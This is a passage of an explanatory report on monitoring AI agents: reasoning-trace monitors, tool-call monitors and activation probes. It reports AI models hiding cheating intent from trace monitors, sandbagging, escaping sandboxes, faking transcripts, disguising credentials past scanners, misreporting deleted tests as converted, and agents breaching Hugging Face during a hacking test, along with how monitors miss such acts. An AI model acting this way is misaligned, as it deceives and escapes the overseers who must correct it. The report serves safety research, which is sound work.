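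A monitor may miss evidence that the trace contains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper by Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and two colleagues, distinguishes three ways trace monitoring can fail. The trace may lack the information, it may present the information in a form that is hard to understand, or it may state the information clearly and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. A better monitor fixes only the third failure, though it may help with the second. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the example of a truthful trace in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

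The best evidence for the third premise is how much monitors improve when they can read the trace. In the OpenAI team's tests, monitors that read only actions and final answers had middling results. Monitors that read only the trace did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and monitors that read all three generally did best. In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes monitoring actions and outputs alone as much less effective than monitoring the trace.

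METR measured the gap in a different setting, in which agents tried to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watched. With GPT-5, access to the trace raised the share of side tasks that monitors caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because its traces were summaries, or because monitors caught it very often without seeing its reasoning, which left little room to improve.

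The value of a trace varies from model to model and is largest where the agent's actions reveal little. It also depends on how capable the monitor is compared with the agent. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. Models with longer horizons were better both at monitoring and at sneaking side tasks past a monitor. When the monitor had no trace to read, the ratio between the agent's and the monitor's horizons seemed to predict how often the agent got a side task past it. This is a problem for a developer whose newest model is more capable than any monitor it can afford to run.

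Traces seem to ease that problem. The OpenAI team found that a weak monitor detected more when it thought longer about each case, and that the extra thinking helped more when the monitor could read the trace.

OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor in these tests than other companies' models, but this may partly be because the usual monitor was GPT-5. Traces may be easier for a monitor to read when they come from models trained in a similar way. The comparison also left out every test that involved tools.

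### Innocent reasoning before a harmful answer

A trace monitor can also fail in the opposite direction from an output classifier. The reasoning looks innocent and the answer is harmful.

In misuse cases, a harmful answer could follow a harmless-looking trace without any deception by the model. For example, a user might disguise a request for weapons information as a school exercise. If the model believes the user, its trace will show a sincere attempt to help a student. The trace contains no bad intent because the model has none, but an output classifier can still flag the answer.

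A model might settle on a harmful course of action in its activations and write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that clean traces could falsely reassure developers for this reason. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

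A trace can score high on coverage and legibility and still contradict the final answer. Emmons and colleagues deliberately gave a full coverage score to traces that contained all the necessary steps, even if other parts contradicted the answer. Their example is a model that plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one, which they leave to a separate evaluation.

Only a check on the answer can catch this failure, and only if it can recognise the harm there. An output classifier trained on weapons chemistry will flag a synthesis route that follows an innocent trace, but not a subtle weakness that an agent has planted in a program. A monitor that reads the whole session covers both trace and answer, but a reassuring explanation in the trace might lead it to pass a harmful answer. A classifier that doesn't read the trace avoids that risk.

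### Training pressure on the trace

The fourth premise is the least secure. Its best-known counterexample comes from Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI. They took a model that sometimes cheated on its tasks and said so in its trace, and penalized it during training for reasoning that showed an intent to cheat. The model could avoid the penalty if it stopped cheating or if it stopped writing about it. With enough training, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

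The result leaves developers with an awkward choice, because the bad reasoning a trace monitor finds seems like an ideal training signal, but training on it can destroy the evidence that made the monitor useful. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* later put direct pressure on traces deliberately, to test whether its evaluations would detect the damage. They did in the simple cases created for the paper.

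A developer can also put pressure on traces without meaning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes several routes:

- The same network writes both the trace and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change how the model writes its reasoning.
- If people who rate answers can also see the traces, their preferences about the reasoning may end up in the reward.
- A penalty on length, which developers may use to save compute, can teach a model to skip steps that a monitor needs.
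- If developers use a trace monitor to find and close loopholes in their training tasks, then over many training runs they may favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice.

Even training that never directly rewards or penalizes the trace could make it harder to read, because reinforcement learning favors whatever reasoning works, whether or not it stays in ordinary English. This risk seemed distant in 2025, when *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale then in use.

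Some researchers want to train the reasoning itself, because rewarding good reasoning might produce safer models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that this may be the right approach even if it makes traces less useful for monitoring. It also suggests that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable if it makes the trace much harder to read. Competition makes this difficult, because the gain in capability is immediate and a less readable trace does no harm until something goes wrong.

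### Models that loop

A design change can weaken the first premise. A looped language model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times before it writes anything. A model with 48 layers and four loops has an effective depth of 192 layers, so it can perform more dependent steps without using text. Some researchers speculated that looping explained why GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

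*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this on small public models, mainly two from the Ouro family, which let researchers change the number of loops without retraining. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and the monitor had to tell from the trace whether the model had relied on it.

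The scoring works as follows. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model gets right with the hint and *b* the share without it. Then at least

*R* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share *m* of those correct answers, the monitorability score is *m*/*R*, up to a maximum of 1. For a model that is right 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, *R* is 0.75. A monitor that flags 60% of the correct answers then scores 0.8. This score counts only misses. A monitor that flagged every case would get full marks, so it is less demanding than OpenAI's.

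When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model to conceal its use of the hint, increasing the loops from four to eight reduced the score on three tasks. It fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Differences in task difficulty, success rate or trace length did not fully explain the drop. In some traces at eight loops, the model treated the hint as an independent check on its own answer or left it out.

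On the other five tasks, deeper looping had little consistent effect on what the trace revealed, but on three of them it significantly lowered the score for monitoring the model's actions. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were harder to monitor overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

That is reassuring about looping itself, though results from models this small may not say much about the largest ones. The comparison with ordinary models is also noisy, because the models differed in training data, training methods and design. The clearest finding is that extra depth made concealment more successful on some tasks when the model was told to conceal.

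### How far models can steer their traces

A model can mislead a trace monitor only if it can control what it writes in the trace while still reasoning well enough to do the task. Researchers call this ability controllability, and they measure it by giving a model a question and an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid a certain word or write in capital letters.

Results from March 2026 were encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models mostly failed to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning traces, although they could easily follow the same instructions in their answers.

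*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that part of this weakness comes from how the trace begins. The open model Qwen3-32B starts its reasoning with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%. An instruction about the trace lowers that only to 99.40%, and the model then continues as usual. Blocking its habitual openings raised its average compliance from about 8% to 25%, and adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it to 49%. With the same changes, OLMo-3.1-32B went from 3% to 23% and then to 37%.

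This suggests that low controllability is partly a habit, which gives weaker protection than an inability would. But the models improved mainly at following instructions to add something to the trace or change its style. They improved less consistently at leaving something out, which a model would need to do to hide a plan. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at omitting, with an average correlation of −0.29.

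Models that were better at adding and restyling mostly had more informative traces, while models that were better at omitting sometimes had less informative ones. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting omission separately, because the average score across all instructions could rise while monitorability stays the same or even improves. They also call for better tests of whether a model can add misleading reasoning, which instructions about capital letters do not measure.

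### The decline that testers measured in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding lower monitorability at most output lengths, even for monitors that read the full context.

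The change in controllability was large. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the card reports that Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The work on habitual openings is a reason not to treat that figure as a direct measure of concealment. But OpenAI also tested concealment directly by telling Astra to evade its monitors. The model could sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

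The sandbagging result matters most for trace monitoring. An agent that sabotages a computer system has to take actions that an action monitor may notice, but a model can sandbag just by giving a wrong answer, which looks like any other mistake. The trace is the main place where a monitor could tell sandbagging from a mistake, so information lost from it is hard to replace.

It also complicates the evidence that Astra is better behaved. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on reasoning traces, some of the drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less.

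UK AISI reported similar findings in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Besides the mathematics result, the institute found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, according to 凤凰网. The models still struggled to do this over traces of tens of thousands of words. They were explicitly told to omit the content, and the institute gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use.

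In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

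The monitor in this test had no reasoning trace to read, so the test doesn't directly measure trace monitors. It does show what a developer would have left if traces stopped being useful, and that fallback has become weaker too.

Models also seem to notice when they are being watched. In one pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. A test in which a model suspects it is being watched may therefore be a poor guide to what it writes when it doesn't, and vice versa.

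Researchers disagree about the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without a reasoning trace, and how well it can control its trace. Models that predicted text better before reasoning training could do more without a trace, and some design changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

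This doesn't directly contradict the 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm. The earlier work measured how much monitors could detect, while the later work measured abilities that a model could use against them, which it can gain long before it uses them. Still, if the later work is right, the fourth premise fails even for a developer who never trains on traces, because ordinary progress is enough to weaken the other three.

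*Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers in 2025 to evaluate monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It suggested that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote that paper and has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. OpenAI published the results for Astra but released the model despite the decline.

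### The case for continuing to read traces

People who still rely on traces acknowledge the decline but mainly argue that it affects some kinds of misbehaviour much more than others. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text (steganography), and infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. When its testers asked Astra to work on a secret mathematics problem during another task, a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always found it. In UK AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning.

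That reply is sound for tasks where the reasoning itself is suspicious. A secret mathematics problem is an easy case, because the model has to write out the working, which has no innocent purpose. But the reasoning for many harmful projects would mostly look like normal work, such as figuring out how a program handles passwords or when a backup runs. A model could write all of that down and omit only the purpose, which might take very little reasoning. So the risk is probably less limited than OpenAI's inference suggests.

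A second reply is that models have so far evaded monitors mostly because testers told them to. OpenAI says this of Astra and adds that it is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Evidence from actual incidents is mildly encouraging. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, commenting personally on the institute's May 2026 report, judged that overseers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, for instance by reading their traces. But Taylor also suggested that conditions may be easier now than they will be later. The Astra card gives one reason to agree, since it records some cases in which the model tried to evade monitoring after learning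 only that a monitor was present.

Developers could train models to write more informative traces. Rewarding a model for traces that pass a monitor can lead to the concealment that Baker and colleagues found. Bakker and Anwar instead describe a reward for traces that carry information about the model's own output, which requires neither a monitor nor labelled examples of bad behaviour. This reward improved monitorability in models whose traces had become less useful through compression, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. It also improved monitorability in models whose traces had not been degraded, making monitors better at predicting unsafe responses.

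This method encourages a model to write down what will determine its answer, even if it could have worked that out silently. It might therefore make up for some of what monitors lose as models need text less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains would survive further training, or a model that adapts to evade its monitor.

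## Monitors that read sequences of tool calls

An action monitor reads an agent's tool calls and their results. An agent can leave its plans out of its reasoning trace, but software can record the actions it takes to delete a file or send an email. Each call may look like ordinary work, so what the monitor catches depends heavily on whether it judges calls one at a time or together.

### A backup that leaves the company

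Suppose a manager asks an agent to back up the company's customer database. The agent reads the customer table, compresses it into a file, uploads it to a host outside the company and deletes a log. It then reports "backup complete".

The report contains no customer records or dangerous instructions, and it may well be true, because a second copy of the data now exists. But the company has lost control of its customers' data, and the log that might have shown where the data went is gone.

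| Step | Filter on the last message | Check on each call alone | Monitor of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer table | Does not read it | Normal for this agent | Normal for a backup |
| Compress it | Does not read it | Normal | The new file holds customer data |
| Upload the file | Does not read it | An upload of a file with unknown contents | Customer data is leaving the company |
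| Delete a log | Does not read it | Routine tidying | The agent is removing a record of the upload |
| "Backup complete" | Harmless text | No call to check | The report omits the outside host and the deleted log |

An agent's final message is its own account of its work, and agents sometimes overstate their success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions of coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study. In the public sessions, agents severely oversold their success 1.8% of the time and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission 1.9% of the time. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.1% and zero. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then falsely told the user that the tests were converted.

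### Step-level and session-level monitoring

Step-level monitoring judges each tool call by itself. Session-level monitoring judges calls in light of the rest of the session.

A step-level monitor needs a permission policy that sets out which tools, files and outside hosts the agent may use. If the company lets agents upload files only to hosts on an approved list, a simple check stops the upload in the backup example without reading the file. The check fails if the outside host is a storage service that employees use every day, because the policy then has to allow it.

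Some step-level monitors use a language model instead of fixed rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that requires elevated permissions before the call runs. The second model can block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

A session-level monitor also needs memory of the earlier steps so that it can connect the compressed file to the customer table and identify the upload as a transfer of customer data. But it still can't determine whether the transfer is wrong. If the manager had hired the outside host to store backups and asked the agent to clear old logs, the same four calls would be what the manager wanted.

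The monitor also needs information about what the user authorised. OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox and published its benchmark results on GitHub, although staff had restricted it to Slack. A monitor without information about that restriction could still have flagged the escape, but not the choice of where to publish.

A persistent agent can also get around step-level checks by trying repeatedly, because each refusal gives it information about what the check blocks. After its model disguised a credential to get past a scanner, OpenAI concluded that models that work for long periods can learn what an approval system misses.

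OpenAI then built a monitor that reads whole sessions, but it missed some actions in replays of earlier incidents. In one, the model explored other running machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI rated both low in severity, although the second was harmless partly by luck.

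### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

Users can deliberately exploit checks that examine one step at a time. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, and the agent completes them without recognising the overall goal.

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor for these attacks. It is a prompted language model that rereads the conversation as it grows and judges whether the requests add up to something harmful. To test it, they rewrote each of a set of harmful agent tasks as a series of innocent-looking requests and had people check the rewritten tasks. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful series harder to recognise.

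*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) retested the 2025 prompts alongside other designs. The researchers started with 582 harmful series from the earlier work, each with three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. These series contained only the user's messages, so they used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to write the agent's replies and tool calls and simulate the tool results. They built another 2,828 sessions around prompt injection.

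Each monitor scored the session as it unfolded, and the researchers allowed it to flag at most 10% of harmless sessions. The results below are for monitors that also ran on Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall on split-up tasks | Recall on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, judging its action | 78% | 82% |
| The session so far, judging the intent behind the tasks together | 96% | No usable threshold |
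| The session so far, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotes that another model extracts from the session so far | 93% | 99.5% |
| The user's messages and tool results so far, with a 2025 prompt | 94% | No usable threshold |

Memory raised recall on split-up tasks from 78% to between 93% and 96%. The 78% without memory is surprisingly high. If every part of a split-up task looked harmless, a monitor that read the parts individually would flag harmful sessions about as often as harmless ones, or about 10% of the time. The monitor probably did better because the parts contained signs of harm. Pramod and colleagues found that agents in many of these sessions did something concretely harmful several requests before the final one. The agent's messages also usually included some reasoning along with the tool calls. A more careful attacker could choose parts that reveal less,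 and the researchers caution that their results don't measure robustness to deliberate attack.

Monitors that judge the content of a conversation and monitors that judge what the agent is doing perform equally well on split-up tasks, but differently on prompt injection. Content monitors check for harmful goals anywhere in the text. In this benchmark, the harmless sessions also contained planted instructions, but the agent ignored them and finished the user's task. The content monitors gave harmless and harmful sessions similar scores. At any threshold that flagged anything, the one that read the full session flagged at least 63% of the harmless sessions, and the one with the 2025 prompt flagged at least 86%. A monitor that judges what the agent is doing can distinguish harmless sessions from harmful ones.

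An operator may want to know that somebody has planted instructions even if the agent ignores them. But if the monitor responds by stopping the session, anyone who can put text on a web page can stop an agent that is behaving well.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite Arike and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors often do better when they read less, which is the reason for the design that extracts quotes first. They also cite Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Monitors that only had more of the history missed the side task, and the one that caught it kept a running account of suspicious behaviour.

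### When the alarm should sound

The recall figures above count a flag raised at any point in the session, even before anything harmful has happened or after the harm is complete. Pramod and colleagues therefore measured whether the monitor's first flag came at a useful time. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it makes the tool call that achieves the overall goal.

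In one session, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window for flagging the attack runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 71 would come too late to stop the theft, and a flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had not yet done anything wrong.

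By this measure the monitors did much worse on split-up tasks. The best, which read extracted quotes, placed its first flag inside the window in 50% of harmful sessions. The monitor that judged current actions with the full history did so in 43%, and the one that judged overall intent in only 17%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold on the same sessions they used for scoring. When they set thresholds on separate data, the Gemma monitors' results fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

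Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. Many came while the agent was still preparing, for example by collecting information it would later misuse. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the results by 14 to 27 points, so a good share of the early flags were only slightly early. For misuse, an operator might reasonably prefer an early flag to a late one. But early flags burden users whose innocent projects begin in the same way, and people whose requests the agent was about to refuse.

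To test how monitors handle refusals, the researchers copied harmful sessions up to the point where the agent first commits to harm and replaced the rest with a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies, well above the 10% limit. The monitor that judged overall intent often gave the refusal itself a very high suspicion score because it reacted to the mention of harm, even though the agent was declining to cause it.

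One model wrote all the sessions and simulated all the tools, and language models marked where harm began in the split-up tasks. When two models marked the same 40 sessions, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The benchmark is better evidence for comparing designs than for estimating how often any of them would succeed in deployment. Its limit of 10% false positives would also be far too loose for most deployed services.

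### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session after it ended. It checked the agent's tool use and reasoning for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

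OpenAI reported that its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest was in custom or local setups. The monitor found agents that encoded commands to get past other checks, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Most of this looked like agents being too eager to finish the user's task. OpenAI had found no case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

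It had also found agents trying to plant instructions for their own users. In one session, something had sent the agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent eventually began to answer with commands, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. A single-step check might have flagged the command, but a reviewer would need to see the hundreds of identical questions before it to understand the behaviour.

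The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, and more. This is reassuring but a weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss carefully hidden sabotage. A scheming model used as a monitor might also cover for another copy of itself. OpenAI partly addressed this by running several monitors over each session, including older models.

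A review after the session would have come too late to save the customer data in the backup example. The 99.9% figure applied only to coding, and that limit mattered a great deal four months later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test, called ExploitGym, without the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

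The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. They used that service as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

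The agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so much of the trouble began with agents that kept working on problems they could not solve.

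No monitor was checking the agents' reasoning and actions for misbehaviour at the time. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, and this was a research workload. The company reports that its current monitor "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) interprets this as evidence that monitoring wasn't running, not that it doesn't work.

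Step-level checks would probably have helped too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its auto-review model on records from the incident, and the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The company's production classifiers would also have flagged the agents' work, but they would have flagged the whole test, because it consists of writing exploits. To stop the breach and let the test continue, a monitor needs information about what OpenAI had authorised, which was attacks on the practice targets but not on Hugging Face.

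The estimate of "more than a day" shouldn't be given too much weight, because OpenAI made it about its own system after investigators knew what to look for. Replaying known incidents also can't establish how many false alarms the monitor would have raised across all the company's research.

Other alarms had already gone off. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service, which had crashed under heavy traffic from the agents. They took the service offline, repaired the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that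 OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

Paging people earlier would therefore have prevented the breach only if they had stopped the run. The monitor might have made them more likely to do so, because a reasoning trace that describes an attack is harder to dismiss than a network scan during a hacking test. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after serious alerts might also have made them more likely to stop it.

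The incident also shows a limit of monitoring each session separately. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board for other agents to use. The theft of a credential, the planning and the credential's use could therefore happen in different sessions. A monitor that reads each session alone may still flag an agent for using a stolen credential, but it can't reconstruct the joint plan without linking the sessions.

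Action monitors also rely on an accurate record. METR found that the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts and developed working techniques for faking tool calls. Henry notes that METR found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Developers can reduce this risk by having software outside the agent's control write the log.

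### Using AI models to audit agent records

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, some of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI models and spent about $400,000 in usage credits. They warned that these models were often unreliable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

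*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well models find misbehaviour in a METR dataset of agent records from software and research tasks, which people had labelled for misbehaviour. The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the records, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use them as monitors.

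At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (an agent cheating to get a better score) and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor flagged one clear case of reward hacking, in which OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with its grading program and altered the scoring function so that it would always pass. The sandbagging result is less informative about real behaviour, because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its work and then removing the instruction from its reasoning.

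OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. In ordinary use the ratio could be worse. Suppose 1.9% of sessions contain serious misbehaviour, the rate Zhang found for weakened oversight in public coding sessions. Among 10,000 sessions, an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 152 of the 190 bad ones and miss 38. It would also raise about 490 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

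Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where an organisation must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for known errors. If an auditor flags a share *q* of all sessions, with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the true share of bad sessions is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, the auditor flags about 6.4% of sessions, and the formula recovers the true 1.9%. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate were 4% and the organisation still assumed 5%, the same 6.4% of flags would mean that 3.2% of sessions were bad, and the organisation's estimate of 1.9% would be about 40% too low. So even for estimating averages, someone has to check a sizeable sample of harmless sessions by hand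 to measure the false positive rate.

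## Probes that read activations

Trace monitors and action monitors both read text, and a model has some control over the text it writes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which exist whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. Probes also use so little compute that a developer can run one on all of a model's traffic.

### What activations are

A language model first represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it, and the model uses the list from the last layer to choose the next token. The lists at each layer are called activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which by the paper's count has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 188,416 numbers per token.

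A person can't read these numbers directly, but similar texts tend to produce similar patterns, and a classifier can learn which patterns accompany harm. The layers also bring in information from earlier tokens, so a probe that reads the activations at one token has access to much more than that token. If a user asks "how do I make it stronger?", the activations at "it" may already reflect what the user was discussing three paragraphs earlier. If the model has worked out what a coded request means, its activations may even represent the meaning that the text disguises.

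### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*).

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The sum in brackets, called the logit, can be any number. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes 95% and −3 becomes 5%.

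Suppose a model had only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5. If the probe's weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and its constant is −1, the logit is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, and the probability of harm is 62%. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations at every token.

According to Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), the standard way to get the weights is to fit a logistic regression to one layer's activations on a labelled dataset. Training changes only *W* and *b*, not the language model, so a developer can add, replace or remove a probe without affecting the model's answers.

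### Training on conversations that turn harmful

Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has to score each token as the model writes, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Training the probe to match that label at every token would train it to flag the harmless start of an exchange that later becomes harmful.

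Take two exchanges that open with the same question about how nerve agents affect the body and the same textbook answer. In the first, the user goes on to get production instructions, so its label is 1. In the second, the user asks about antidotes, so its label is 0. The text of the shared opening is identical, so the activations are identical too, and the probe has to give both openings the same probability *p*. The total penalty at each of those tokens is

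−ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. If the probe correctly gives the opening a 2% probability of harm, the penalty is 3.9. If it gives 50%, the penalty is only 1.4. Plain training therefore pushes the probe towards suspicion of harmless text because of what some users ask afterwards.

Anthropic made two changes. The first is to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

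If one token has a logit of 6 and the 15 before it each have a logit of −2, the average is −1.5, well on the harmless side. A single spike can't trigger the probe alone, but a harmful passage raises the average by keeping the logits high for many tokens. In use, Anthropic replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight and needs only one stored number.

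The second change is to the loss, which now gives more weight to tokens where the probe is more confident of harm:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*).

BCE is the penalty Anthropic used for its 2025 output classifier. *τ* controls how sharply the weights concentrate. When *τ* is very small, only the highest-scoring token counts, which resembles training on the maximum, a method that was unstable in 2025. When *τ* is very large, all tokens count equally, as in the plain method. Anthropic set *τ* to 1.

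Suppose the shared opening is 1,000 tokens long with an averaged logit of −4, and the harmful part of the first exchange is 100 tokens long with a logit of 3. Each harmful token has about 1,100 (*e*⁷) times the weight of an opening token, and the whole opening has less than 1% of the total weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

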